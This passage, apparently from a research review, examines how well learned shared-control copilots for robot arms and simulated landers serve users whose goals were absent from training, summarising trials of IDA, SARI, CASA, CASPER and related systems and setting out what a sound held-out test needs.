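Recent copilot tests that withhold a target, an object or a task are hard to find. The clearest example is by Zhou and colleagues, who combined a person's commands with those of a pretrained policy that follows written instructions. The policy was given the person's goal, so the tests cover held-out layouts and instructions but don't show whether a copilot can infer an unfamiliar goal.

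In simulation, an expert user worked on ten tasks from a benchmark that changes familiar scenes in four ways. The tasks covered two of these changes, giving the robot a different instruction and swapping the positions of objects. The policy alone succeeded in 15.0 percent of attempts, the user alone in 98.8 percent, and the three versions of the combined system in 92.6 to 97.4 percent.

The pretrained policy saved this user time and effort on unfamiliar layouts but didn't raise the success rate on any of them. With the policy's help, the average successful attempt took between 11.1 and 13.2 seconds instead of 46.0, and the user gave commands in at most 30 percent of steps. The combined system succeeded 1 to 6 percentage points less often than the user alone, though about 80 points more often than the policy alone.

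The cream-cheese test placed the package progressively farther from its training position. Once the displacement reached 15 centimeters, the policy alone succeeded in 22.9 percent of attempts, while two versions of the combined system succeeded in 94.4 and 93.3 percent. With the combined system, a person could guide the arm through the unfamiliar part of the movement and then let the policy finish a grasp it had already learned.

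How easily a person can do this depends on the rule for sharing control. One version gives the policy and the person equal weight whenever the person is giving a command. If they command opposite movements at the same speed, the arm stops. Another version gives the policy a weight of

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. When the commands agree, the policy has 99.8 percent of the control, and when they are opposite it has 0.2 percent. This lets a person stop the policy by pushing directly against it.

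Partial disagreement is harder to handle. If the person's command points 60 degrees away from the policy's, c is 0.5 and the policy keeps 95 percent of the control. With commands of equal size, the arm moves only about 2 degrees away from the policy's direction. To move it 60 degrees away, the person would have to aim about 94 degrees away. An expert watching the arm can learn to exaggerate like this, but someone who expects the arm to follow the joystick may feel ignored. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreement is a weakness, and give the example of a policy that goes left around an obstacle when the user wants to go right. In every version, the policy also takes full control as soon as the person stops giving commands, so someone who pauses to think may see the arm start moving toward a target from training.

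In another test from the same work, the policy was trained in three versions of a simulated kitchen and then carried out chains of five familiar tasks in a fourth. It completed 63.3 percent of chains alone and 76.7 percent with a person's help. The person alone completed none within the usual time limit and 46.7 percent when given three times as long. Here the combination did better than either alone, probably because the policy was already good at the tasks.

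Other recent copilots either have no held-out test or hold out only the surroundings. *Assistron* (2026) sends the user's spoken request to a pretrained policy and lets the user take part in the difficult moments, so it too is told the goal. *Diffusion-SAFE* shows its system taking over from a driver on maps absent from training, but the driver's goal of getting around the map safely stays the same.

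*NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copilot for multi-fingered robot hands. It moves the fingers while a person moves the arm and controls the progress of the grasp with a single lever. One grasping program, trained on four objects including a water bottle and a paper cup, produced a suitable grip for each without visual input. The researchers tested it on the same four objects and state that this does not demonstrate generalization to unseen ones. On six real tasks, an operator completed all 20 attempts at each task with the copilot, and between 0 and 75 percent with a system that copied the operator's finger movements. This comparison has a good unassisted baseline but no split between training and test objects.

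The design also uses a fixed list of hand skills. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks one for each stage. If the operator needs a skill that isn't on the list, such as turning a key, the model can only offer one of the others. The operator can move the lever back to undo the finger movement and trigger a new choice, but that choice would come from the same list.

### What a sound held-out test needs

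To test new goals, designers first need to separate training goals from test goals for every part of the system that learns. In IDA, this covers the value function, the diffusion copilot and the list of goals. The surrogate pilot is an exception because it has to know how to reach the new goal, so designers can train it on every goal and withhold some only from the copilot. They should also report results separately for new goals that lie between the training goals and for those beyond them, since a copilot may do well on the first kind and still fail on the second.

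The baseline should be the same pilot attempting the same new goals without assistance. Comparing the copilot's results on new and familiar goals is also useful, but it cannot replace this baseline, because a new goal may be harder to reach. The results of Zhou and colleagues illustrate that comparing an assisted person with an autonomous policy can make assistance look essential for someone who does not need it.

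The test also needs pilots of different abilities and a count of how each attempt ends. Suppose designers train a block-pushing copilot on pushes into a left and a right zone, then ask pilots to push the block into a new zone between them. These invented results show what a success rate for one weak pilot could miss:

| Pilot | Reached the new zone | Ended in a training zone | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
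| Weak, alone | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Weak, with copilot | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Competent, alone | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Competent, with copilot | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The weak pilot's success rate rises by 10 points, but the competent pilot's falls by 28, even though that pilot knows how to reach the new zone. Reporting only the weak pilot's result would make the copilot appear to generalize. Most of the competent pilot's lost attempts end in a zone from the training data, so the copilot is taking the block to the wrong place rather than just slowing the pilot down, which would have caused timeouts.

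None of the tests with new targets, layouts or pilots described above measures how often episodes end at a training goal. Reacher would need a different measure, because the fingertip does not stop permanently at a wrong target. Researchers could record how often the copilot's changes move the fingertip closer to a training location and farther from the pilot's target.

Detecting occasional steering to the wrong place also takes many attempts. If a copilot does this in 5 percent of attempts, a test of 30 attempts will miss it about one time in five. Even if it never happens in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

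## Blinded trials of people piloting with and without a copilot

People, unlike surrogate pilots, can change their plans and learn how a copilot treats their commands, so a copilot can perform very differently with them than in simulation. In the 2020, 2023 and 2024 trials described below, people flew or steered with and without a learned copilot and were not told which condition they were in. Only the 2020 trial included a task outside the copilot's training.

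### Floating targets for a copilot trained on landing

Schaff and Walter recruited 16 people to fly the simulated lander. All of them used the same copilot, which had trained with programs that imitated novices trying to land. Each person did two tasks, landing between the flags and flying to a randomly placed point above the ground. Some of these points were in a top corner of the screen, where the training flights did not go. The copilot received no information about which task the person was doing.

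In the unassisted condition, participants flew with a placebo copilot that passed on every command unchanged. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and copilots so that improvement with practice would not favor either copilot. Before each test, participants practiced for 10 to 20 episodes alone and then for 10 to 20 with a copilot. The test lasted 20 episodes for each combination of task and copilot.

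With the copilot, participants landed successfully in 90 percent of episodes on average. Success rates rose and crash rates fell in both tasks. Schaff and Walter tested each participant's improvement separately. The largest p-value among the 16 participants was 0.00001 for landing and 0.004 for floating targets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the copilot had no effect.

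These p-values also indicate how much each person improved. For 20 episodes with the copilot and 20 without, the published landing value, 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, is exactly what a two-sided test gives for someone who went from 0 successful landings to 13. By the same calculation, a p-value of 0.004 or less requires at least 8 more successes out of 20, so every participant's success rate with floating targets must have risen by at least 40 percentage points.

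Simulation had not predicted this. With the same copilot, the program that imitated novices almost stopped crashing but still rarely landed successfully. People could use the extra time in the air to find their way to the flags, but the program could not.

The copilot's training suited both tasks because the reward favored slow, upright flight and did not include landing. A pilot who flies this way is in a good position to land or to reach a point in the air, and novices fail at both mainly because they lose control of the craft. The copilot could help participants reach floating targets without recognizing the targets, because the participants did all the navigating.

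The trial is good evidence that crash prevention carries over to a new task with the same vehicle, as long as the task does not require anything the reward penalizes. It provides little evidence about tasks that need a fast dive or deliberate contact. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from maneuvers absent from training, because Schaff and Walter pooled all the floating targets, some of which probably lay close to the paths of ordinary landing flights. The targets in the top corners would be a stricter test, because they are near the edges that the copilot had learned to avoid.

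### The same method on a quadrotor

Schaff and Walter ran a similar trial in which 16 people flew a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to a floating target. This copilot had trained on the same task with simulated pilots that imitated novices, so the goals were of a kind it had seen in training. Participants again flew 20 test episodes with the copilot and 20 with a placebo, in random order.

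The results were weaker. Seven of the 16 participants succeeded significantly more often with the copilot, and 11 crashed significantly less. The test could detect only large changes. Someone who reached 8 of 20 targets alone, for example, would have needed to reach 15 with the copilot for the gain to be significant. The nine participants whose success rate did not rise significantly may have improved a little, stayed the same or done worse.

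At least four participants crashed significantly less with the copilot but did not succeed significantly more. Every episode ends in a crash, a success or a timeout, so the copilot probably turned many of these participants' crashes into timeouts. Schaff and Walter observed that it often overrode commands in order to stabilize the drone, and that more attempts timed out as a result.

One likely reason for the difference between the vehicles is how they move sideways. The lander has side thrusters that can push it across the screen while it stays nearly upright, but a quadrotor has to tilt, and the copilot's reward favored level flight. The copilot held people back from the target they wanted, even though the training pilots had flown to targets of the same kind. It had no information about any target, so it was not steering people toward a different one.

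### Landing and reaching with a diffusion copilot

In their own trial, Yoneda and colleagues had 17 people land the craft and fly it to floating targets, with and without their diffusion copilot. As in the simulations, the goals were hidden from the copilot but familiar from its training. Participants practiced for 10 episodes in each condition, then flew 10 test episodes in each, for a total of 170 test episodes per condition in each task.

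The table also includes the simulations' inactive program, which gives no commands. "Neither" means that the craft stayed intact and inside the area but did not reach the goal in time. A gentle landing at the wrong site would count as "Neither".

| Task | Who was flying | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the area | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | People alone | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
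| Landing | People with copilot | 32.4% | 61.2% | 6.5% |
| Landing | Inactive program with copilot | 27.0% | 19.0% | 54.0% |
| Reaching | People alone | 17.1% | 82.9% | 0.0% |
| Reaching | People with copilot | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Reaching | Inactive program with copilot | 19.7% | 58.3% | 22.0% |

In landing, the copilot raised people's success rate from 3 in 170 episodes to 55 in 170. The inactive program did almost as well with the copilot, and the gap of 5 percentage points could easily be chance at this sample size. People also crashed about three times as often as the inactive program, so their commands must often have disrupted flights that the copilot would have kept under control.

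People's commands helped the copilot find the right place. Of the 66 assisted landing attempts that didn't end in a crash, 55 (83 percent) ended at the right site, compared with 33 percent for the inactive program. Part of this difference may come from easy landing sites, where people would both crash less and reach the right site more often. In the reaching task, people with the copilot succeeded 15 percentage points more often than the inactive program, a gap too large to be chance.

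According to the same table, at most 11 of the 170 assisted landing attempts (6.5 percent) could have ended in a gentle landing at the wrong site, which limits how much steering there can have been. The reaching results allow no such estimate, because every failure was a crash or a flight out of the area. The copilot could have caused some of these failures by copying demonstrations of flights toward a target near the edge, but pilot error would produce the same outcome.

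Yoneda and colleagues also tested 14 people with a real robot arm. Participants watched a live video feed and used a game controller to place a disk with a hole in it on one of two posts. Each person practiced three times with the copilot and three times without, then made five test attempts each way from the same starting positions. The success rate was 89 percent without the copilot (about 8 failures in 70 attempts) and 100 percent with it. The average attempt took 209 control steps without the copilot and 144 with it.

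These participants were competent without help, so the trial could have shown the copilot making their performance worse. It did not, but the copilot had been trained on both posts. Yoneda and colleagues note that it often strongly corrected movements away from both posts, which they describe as unreasonable inputs, but someone who wanted to put the disk on the table would have to make these movements.

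### Selective intervention and landings in the wrong place

McMahan and colleagues had eight people who had never played the game fly alone, with an always-on diffusion copilot, and with IDA, which intervenes selectively. Each person flew three blocks of 30 episodes in every condition, or 270 in total. As in the simulations, the landing site was always one of nine familiar positions.

| Outcome | Alone | Always-on copilot | IDA |
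|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Timed out after 30 seconds | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed outside the flags | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

Participants had a significantly higher success rate with IDA than in either of the other conditions (p < 0.01, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). With eight participants, the two-sided version of this test can give a p-value this low only if all eight did better with IDA.

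The always-on copilot prevented the most crashes, but 28 percent of its flights ended in a timeout or a landing in the wrong place. About 17 percent of its intact landings were outside the flags, compared with about 1 percent when people flew alone. This comparison is not entirely fair, since people rarely landed without the copilot and may have managed it only when the site was easy to reach.

IDA is a better comparison because it also prevented most crashes, but its participants landed outside the flags in 0.0 percent of attempts. Crashes that the always-on copilot softened are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 14.4 percent. The always-on copilot probably also interfered with people's ability to reach the site.

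The interference affected every participant. McMahan and colleagues report a standard error of 3.6 points around the 14.4 percent average, but this figure is more likely a standard deviation, because some other values in the same table are too large to be standard errors. If so, with eight participants, each must have landed outside the flags in at least roughly 5 percent of attempts.

This still does not prove that the copilot steered toward a mode of the training distribution, because McMahan and colleagues do not report whether the stray landings clustered at the other eight sites or fell just beyond the flags. The copilot's forward diffusion ratio was also lower than the ratio that worked best for landing in simulation, and a different setting might have changed the stray landings and the timeouts.

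The timeouts are also ambiguous. Nobody timed out when flying alone, so the copilot or people's reactions to it must have caused them. The copilot might have steered toward the wrong site while the person successfully resisted until time ran out. Its corrections might instead have merely kept the craft in the air, which would produce the same record.

IDA intervened most often at the start of an episode, when the game gives the craft a random push, and just before touchdown. Steadying the craft at the start would help someone with almost any goal, but help at touchdown is useful only to someone who wants to land. Everyone in the trial wanted to land, and every landing site was on the list that IDA checks.

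### What small samples, practice and weak baselines do to the results

These trials collected hundreds of episodes, but from only 8 to 17 people each. If all eight participants improve, the true share of people who would benefit could still be as low as about 69 percent, and if all 16 out of 16 improve, it could be as low as 83 percent. Participants in the trials by Schaff and Walter and by Yoneda and colleagues averaged 25 to 28 years old, so the results may not apply to older users or to people who have difficulty moving a joystick.

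Most newer trials are no larger. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a cursor-control trial with 12 people. They tried manual control, the copilot of Reddy and colleagues, IDA, the paper's new method, and a version in which they set the level of assistance themselves. The last option is relevant to unfamiliar goals because it lets people reduce help that gets in their way. All participants used the same three layouts of goals and obstacles. In the *Assistron* trial, 17 novices rearranged objects with a robot arm and used the joystick for about half as long with assistance as without it.

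Practice can also affect the comparisons. Schaff and Walter randomized the order of conditions, but McMahan and colleagues don't say whether they did. If every sequence ran in the order they list the conditions, people always flew with IDA last, after 30 more episodes of practice than with the always-on copilot and 60 more than alone. That could account for some of the gap between the two assisted conditions, but it could hardly explain a rise from 14 to 92 percent.

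*Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) studied learning directly, comparing participants' driving in the first rounds with their driving in evaluation rounds after practice. Its 50 participants drove a simulated car without assistance, then with it. The same design could show whether people who fly with a copilot get better at reaching a new goal or only learn to work around the copilot.

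Blinding keeps participants in these trials from expecting one condition to be better before they start, but it can't hide a large difference in performance. Someone who crashes nearly every flight and then lands most of them will notice the change, and may try harder or give up sooner depending on which condition they think they are in.

The largest problem with using these trials to judge how copilots handle unfamiliar goals is that most participants could barely fly. When people succeed in only 2 or 14 percent of attempts alone, almost any help with stability will look impressive, and a copilot that steers can hardly lower their success rate. The kind of benefit also depends on skill. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, a trial with 16 people on three assembly tasks, the copilot raised novices' success rate and mainly made experienced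 operators more efficient.

People who flew the lander with a diffusion copilot succeeded 32 percent of the time in one trial and 68 percent in another, which shows how much the results depend on the version of the game, the amount of practice and the copilot's settings. Schaff and Walter's floating-target trial has a similar weakness. Every participant gained at least 40 percentage points with the copilot, so none can have reached more than 60 percent of the targets alone. People who could already reach nearly all of them might have found the same copilot a hindrance, as some of the quadrotor pilots apparently did.

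## Robot-arm studies in which the user attempts a new task

Robot arms are better than the flying games for testing whether a copilot steers a capable user to the wrong place, because most people can move an arm to an object with a joystick if they have enough time. Researchers can also give users a task that was absent from the copilot's training.

### When the target is missing from the list

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. One of the copilots they compared inferred the goal from a list of object positions that included the two objects in front but not the target.

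Participants took significantly longer with this copilot than with no help at all. The arm kept switching between the two listed objects while the user tried to drive it past them, and one participant concluded that the task was impossible. The copilot's confidence in each object followed this formula:

confidence = 0.3 · (agreement with the user's command) + 0.7 · e^(−d)

Here d is the distance to the object. If d is in meters, a hand 10 centimeters from a listed object gets 0.63 from the second term. Pushing directly away from the object subtracts only 0.3, which is too little to cancel the 0.63. The copilot's share of control rose with its confidence, up to a limit of 80 percent. Belsare and colleagues think participants could reach the target only because of that limit.

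The researchers designed this layout to be easy without assistance and hard with it. It shows how badly assistance can fail when the user's goal is missing from training, but not how often that would happen in a kitchen.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, recorded a similar failure when a user tried to open a drawer. The arm's list of goals contained a notepad and a roll of tape but not the drawer, which was next to the notepad. The copilot helped at first, because the drawer and the notepad lay in the same direction. When the user turned toward the drawer, the copilot kept pulling toward the notepad, and the arm got stuck between the two commands. This is a single illustrative case with no failure rate, and the researchers left the list-based copilot out of the rest of their tests on new tasks.

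### Stopping the help when no known goal fits

A copilot could avoid these deadlocks by returning control to the pilot when it does not recognize the goal, which is called hand-back. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built such a system, called CASA. Instead of comparing the known goals with one another, as ordinary goal inference does, CASA measures how well each one explains the user's movement on its own:

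c = n · k / (2 · (λ + extra cost))

Here n is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of components in an action, and λ is a constant that limits the estimate. The extra cost is the cost of the user's path so far, completed in the best way from where the arm is now, minus the cost of the best path to that goal from the start. A user heading straight for a known goal adds almost no extra cost, so c is high.

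The user has 1/c of the control, or full control when c is below 1. After 20 steps with three-component actions, ignoring λ, an extra cost of 10 gives c = 3, so the user has a third of the control. An extra cost of 60 gives c = 0.5, so the copilot stops helping. If c is below a threshold for every known goal, the system asks the user to demonstrate the new task and learns a cost function from the demonstrations.

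Eleven people tested CASA on a simulated seven-jointed arm that they moved with a keyboard. They reached for a known goal, then for an unknown one, and then tried to pour from a cup at an unknown place. They also did these tasks without help and with another copilot, which takes more control as the arm approaches the goal the copilot has inferred. On the known goal, CASA did about as well as the other copilot. On the two new tasks, participants pressed significantly fewer keys with CASA than with the other copilot (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005).

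At first, CASA did not make the new tasks easier than working alone, because it had returned control to the user. After five demonstrations of each task, it reduced the number of key presses in both. It also made the pouring movement more efficient, but it did not improve efficiency or accuracy in the simple reaching task.

On the pouring task, the distance-based copilot scored better than the other methods on a measure of efficient movement. Zurek and colleagues explain that it forced users to the wrong goal, so they moved smoothly but never poured. The copilot would therefore have appeared successful in an evaluation based only on smooth movement.

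### Learning tasks from the user's own repetitions

CASA separates helping from learning, so the user has to stop and teach. Jonnavittula and Losey introduced SARI in 2021, which learns from ordinary use instead. It is based on the idea that people who rely on an assistive arm repeat the same tasks day after day, so the arm can learn to help with a task after the user has done it a few times. An extended version of the study by Jonnavittula and colleagues added a mathematical analysis, a test of how many tasks SARI can hold, and two more user studies.

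SARI has three learned parts:

1. An encoder turns the movement so far, meaning the arm's positions and the user's commands, into a short code z that stands for the task.
2. A policy takes the code and the arm's current position and produces the copilot's action a_R. The researchers train the encoder and the policy together to predict the command that the user gave next in earlier interactions.
3. A discriminator judges whether the current behavior resembles anything the user has done before. Its output sets β, the copilot's share of control in a = β · a_R + (1 − β) · a_H.

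The system returns control to the user when the user's behavior looks unfamiliar. It retrains between interactions, so it can learn to recognize a new task within the same day.

To give the discriminator examples of unfamiliar behavior, the researchers bent recorded movements slightly at random. The discriminator therefore learned to distinguish familiar movements from slightly distorted versions of them. A very different task, such as turning a key, could resemble neither group, and the training does not determine what the discriminator will output for it.

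The discriminator also uses only the latest position and command to decide whether to return control, although the encoder uses the history of the interaction. A user who pushes steadily toward an unfamiliar target for five seconds therefore gives the discriminator no more evidence than one who pushes that way for an instant.

Jonnavittula and colleagues left the robot's own actions out of the encoder's input so that those actions could not reinforce the system's first guess about the user's goal. This solves only part of the problem. The input still includes the arm's position, which the robot's actions have changed, so when the system pulls the arm toward a familiar drawer, the input also becomes more like the input from earlier attempts to open that drawer.

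### How far from the new goal the arm can end up

Jonnavittula and colleagues derived a bound on the distance between the arm and a new goal g\* when all earlier interactions went to a known goal g. They assumed that the user's command is proportional to the remaining distance, plus random noise, and that the policy has learned the earlier behavior perfectly.

If β stays fixed at its maximum β_max, the result follows from the blending formula. The copilot pulls toward g, the user pulls toward g\*, and the arm settles where the two commands cancel:

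error = β_max · |g\* − g|

With β_max = 0.6 and goals 20 centimeters apart, the arm settles 12 centimeters from the object the user wants and 8 centimeters from the old one. A real person would probably notice this and push harder, but the model does not include that response.

When the discriminator has some doubt, the bound is smaller:

error ≤ E[β] · σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_H²) · |g\* − g|

Here E[β] is the average value of β, σ_D is the noise in the user's earlier commands, and σ_H is the noise in the current ones. E[β] falls quickly as the goals move apart. Taking both noise levels as 0.1 meters and β_max as 1, the two formulas give these values:

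| Distance between the old and new goals | Bound on the final error |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 30 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 40 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 50 cm | 0.1 cm |

The user is worst off when the new goal is close to an old one. With these values, the bound equals the full distance between the goals when they are up to about 20 centimeters apart, so the arm could stay at the old goal.

On a new goal, error is lower if the user's past commands were precise, because the discriminator learned a narrow range of familiar behavior. Error is also lower if the user's current commands are imprecise, because they look less familiar. But on a known task, the same imprecision would make the system withdraw help that the user needs.

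Simulations of a one-dimensional system, with 10,000 runs for each new goal, closely matched the second formula. For nearby goals, the measured errors were always below the maximum given by the first formula. Tests on a real arm with a simulated user showed the same pattern.

The distances in the table are still poor predictions for other systems because the analysis sets β equal to a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of length. With distances in centimeters instead of meters, the same formulas give a bound of about 0.1 centimeters for goals 20 centimeters apart. The general shape doesn't depend on the unit. The error is small for goals that are very close together or far apart and largest in between.

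### Simulated users and the number of tasks SARI can hold

Before running tests with people, Jonnavittula and colleagues paired real and simulated arms with simulated users, mostly on familiar tasks. In one test, a simulated user guided the arm for half a second toward a can of soup, a notepad or a tape measure, and the arm had to finish the movement. After three or five demonstrations of each goal, SARI brought the arm closer to the right object than a policy without a separate encoder did.

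In one simulation, SARI was trained on five repetitions of opening a drawer, and the simulated user then alternated between the drawer and a cup that SARI had never reached for. When reaching for the cup, the user spent no more time at the controls than it did without assistance, and often spent less. The two movements began similarly, so SARI could automate the start of the reach.

The resemblance that left the user stuck between the notepad and the drawer was therefore useful here. Whether such a resemblance helps depends on whether the copilot returns control to the user when the new task departs from the old one.

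To find out how many tasks SARI could learn, the researchers taught it up to 20 randomly placed goals, one after another, and tested it on all the goals learned so far. The final error stayed about the same as the number of goals grew. They repeated the test with up to eight kitchen skills, such as stabbing fruit or pushing a bowl, and performance fell as SARI learned more skills. Different skills take the arm through similar positions, making it harder for SARI to recognize which one the user has started. In both tests, SARI did better than a set of 20 policies that returned control to the user when they disagreed. Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest using separate models for separate settings, such as cooking and eating.

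These tests cover only tasks the system had learned, so they don't show whether it still returns control for a new task once it has learned many others. That probably becomes harder, because a new goal is more likely to lie near a learned one. If goals fall at random on a table one meter square, a new goal lies within 20 centimeters of a single learned goal about one time in ten. With 20 learned goals, it lies that close to at least one of them almost nine times in ten.

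### Three studies of SARI with people

Ten people took part in the first study, which both versions of the paper report. They used a joystick and a seven-jointed arm in three stages:

- They reached for the notepad and the tape, which were known goals. SARI reduced the time at the controls about as much as the copilot with a goal list did (p = 0.37 and p = 0.20 for the difference), and both were significantly better than no help.
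- They performed two new tasks, reaching a cup and opening a drawer, nine times each. The system retrained after every three attempts. After six repetitions of the drawer task, people spent significantly less time at the controls than when working alone.
- They returned to earlier tasks. A model trained on everything helped about as much as one trained only on the task at hand, so learning the new tasks had not noticeably damaged the old ones.

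The drawer was no longer new when SARI helped with it. The second stage is therefore good evidence that the system can learn a task from a handful of repetitions, but weaker evidence about the first attempt. The only assisted comparison on a new task was the single drawer deadlock.

The second study tested hand-back more directly. Ten new participants used a six-jointed arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour from a can of soup into the pan, and stir the pan with a spatula. The system had been trained only on dropping the lemon when they first poured, and only on dropping and pouring when they first stirred. They made three attempts at each with SARI, with CASA and without assistance. Jonnavittula and colleagues limited β to 0.6 and, to save time, trained the models on expert demonstrations.

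On both new tasks, participants took significantly longer with CASA. Its average confidence was close to the maximum of 0.6, so it almost always treated the new task as a known one. SARI's average confidence was significantly lower, and the researchers conclude that it correctly returned control.

The difference is probably real, but the statistics overstate how precisely the study measured it, because the main tests treat all 90 attempts at a task as independent although they came from ten people. In its tests of confidence, the paper reports exactly the same statistic for pouring and stirring, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

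CASA's failure is surprising because it gave users control on new tasks in the study by Zurek and colleagues. The known goals in that study were places to reach, with a cost based on distance. In the later study by Jonnavittula and colleagues, the known tasks were skills, and CASA had to learn their costs from demonstrations. The size of a learned cost can be arbitrary, and halving it roughly doubles CASA's confidence when λ is small. Jonnavittula and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of CASA, which opposed users more than SARI did even on familiar tasks. Poorly learned costs could therefore explain much of the result, so it does not show that CASA fails on skills in general.

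The limit on β did not guarantee that participants could override the copilot. If the copilot and the user command equal speeds in opposite directions and β is 0.6, the arm moves in the copilot's direction at a fifth of that speed. The user would have to command more than 1.5 times the copilot's speed to move the arm the other way.

The third study was a one-hour pilot with one disabled adult who operates robot arms every day. The participant watched the arm over a live video feed and moved it through a web page with their wheelchair joystick. They dropped the lemon and poured the soup once with each of the three methods. Both CASA and SARI reduced the time the participant spent giving commands, and SARI opposed the participant less than CASA did. But the system had already learned both tasks, so the pilot didn't test whether hand-back works for this user.

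### Misses and false alarms

A hand-back system can miss a new task and keep helping as if it were a known one, as CASA did with the soup, or raise a false alarm on a known task and leave the user without help. False alarms occurred in SARI's simulations with an alternative method that returned control when repeated samples from its own policy varied too much. Small deviations were enough to trigger it, so it rarely helped the user lift a glass, even though it had seen the user do so five times. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy user who attempts a known task may also appear to be doing something new.

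Zurek et al. and Jonnavittula et al. report average confidence, time and effort, but neither reports a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Averages can hide brief mistakes. A copilot that pulls the arm away for one second at the moment of grasping could spoil the attempt while barely changing its average confidence over 30 seconds.

A detector's error rates matter because new tasks are presumably much rarer than familiar ones. If 5 percent of attempts are new, and a detector misses 10 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the rest, then in 1,000 attempts it returns control correctly 45 times and needlessly 95 times. About two thirds of the times it returns control, it is wrong. Frequent checks create more chances for false alarms. CASA updated its estimate twice a second, which is 60 decisions in a 30-second task. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm,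 about 45 percent of familiar tasks would include at least one. Real errors would tend to occur together, so fewer tasks would be affected, but the interruptions would last longer.

No detector can recognize a new task while the user's movements are identical to those of an old one. For example, the user who wanted the drawer at first gave commands that suited the notepad. Waiting for more evidence reduces these misses but delays help on every familiar task.

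*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a vision-language model several times in parallel to guess what the user wants, and offers help only if enough of the guesses agree. In offline tests, removing this check raised the rate of false predictions, however much of the user's movement the model had seen. The tests covered only which familiar skill and visible object the user had in mind, so they don't give a miss rate for tasks outside the system's skills.

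Agreement at one moment is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) reports that the leading guess of such models often switches back and forth over time. The paper adds that recognizing a task does not establish that the robot can carry it out. A system could correctly infer that the user wants to open a refrigerator and still pull the handle the wrong way, and a test of goal recognition alone would miss this failure.

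### People using latent actions

A latent-action decoder limits which motions the joystick can produce, so studies of new tasks would be especially useful for such decoders. But the studies with people mostly test whether the decoder makes the kinds of task that were demonstrated easier.

Losey and colleagues ran two studies in 2019, one on eating and one on cooking. Participants completed the tasks more efficiently with latent actions than with earlier shared-autonomy methods or the standard way of controlling an assistive arm. Jeon and colleagues, who also used eating tasks, compared latent actions with direct joystick control of the robot's hand and tested the effect of adding goal inference. They trained their decoder on 20 minutes of demonstrations in which people moved the arm by hand, and participants practiced for up to five minutes with each method.

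The longer paper by Losey and colleagues describes four studies in which non-disabled adults controlled a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. One compared latent actions with existing recordings of people using shared autonomy to reach for marshmallows. The researchers then tried the method with disabled adults, making this one of the few lines of work to include its intended users.

A suitable test would ask participants to perform a motion absent from the demonstrations, such as lifting a plate to a shelf, and compare the decoder with mode switching. Adding language input would also be useful. Fu and colleagues mention work that uses a person's spoken or written corrections to refine how the controls move the arm. An instruction might select the right movement among several demonstrated ones, but it could not supply a missing one unless the model had learned that movement from other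 data. A test with language would therefore have to exclude the movement itself from training, not just the wording of the instruction.

### Goals found by cameras and language models

Recent systems try to avoid missing goals by building the list of possible goals during use. The system that Belsare and colleagues tested detects objects with a camera on the robot's hand and treats each as a possible goal. It therefore found the target behind the two other objects, and participants reached it faster and with less effort than with the incomplete list. The system in *GUIDER* (2026) similarly spreads its estimate over all feasible grasps in a scene instead of a fixed set of targets. In both cases the object can be new to the system, but the user's goal must still be to grasp something.

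CASPER covers more activities, including pouring, pushing doors and pressing buttons. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 13 able-bodied people completed 88.9 percent of attempts with it and 76.4 percent by themselves. Success fell to between 40 and 45 percent when two older methods chose the target, even though CASPER supplied the skill the user wanted. CASPER asks the user to confirm its guess before it acts, so a wrong guess leads to an extra key press instead of an unwanted movement. But the researchers wrote its library of skills in advance, so a user who wants something outside it has to do it without help.

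The system that Fu and colleagues tested with 12 people comes nearest to helping with a truly new goal. Its language model proposes goals and writes the code for movements toward them, so neither the goals nor the movements have to come from a prepared list. If the user's commands match none of the proposals, the system returns control to the user. Participants spent less time controlling the arm than with earlier methods, including on tasks new to the system, but they still had to correct the generated movements.

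The goals that the language model rates as likely then replace the designers' list. Fu and colleagues mention throwing the mustard and putting a sponge in the microwave as possible but unlikely goals, and a model that proposes only likely goals would leave them out. At best, a user with such a goal gets control back. If the user's movement begins like one toward a more ordinary goal, the user may first have to resist help toward that goal.

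Spoken requests, as in *Assistron*, avoid this problem. The robot did not know the arrangement of objects that participants were trying to restore, and they gave commands 56.5 percent of the time, about a quarter of it by voice. Speech is a sensible way to communicate an unusual goal, but using it does not test whether a copilot can recognize such a goal from movement. Many disabled users also cannot rely on speech, as Belsare and colleagues point out.

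People who cannot use a joystick may control an arm through a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands. Jonnavittula and colleagues say that SARI could take its input from such a device, but they tested it only with a joystick and a web page. Noisier commands would make hand-back harder, since a detector would have to distinguish an unfamiliar goal from a larger amount of ordinary error.

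## What users report about control, trust and being overridden

Most of the trials with people also included a questionnaire, and the answers help show whether participants noticed the copilot's steering. People who notice it can push back or stop using the copilot. None of the trials asked participants during an attempt whose goal the copilot was pursuing, so the evidence comes from ratings they gave afterward.

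### What participants rated

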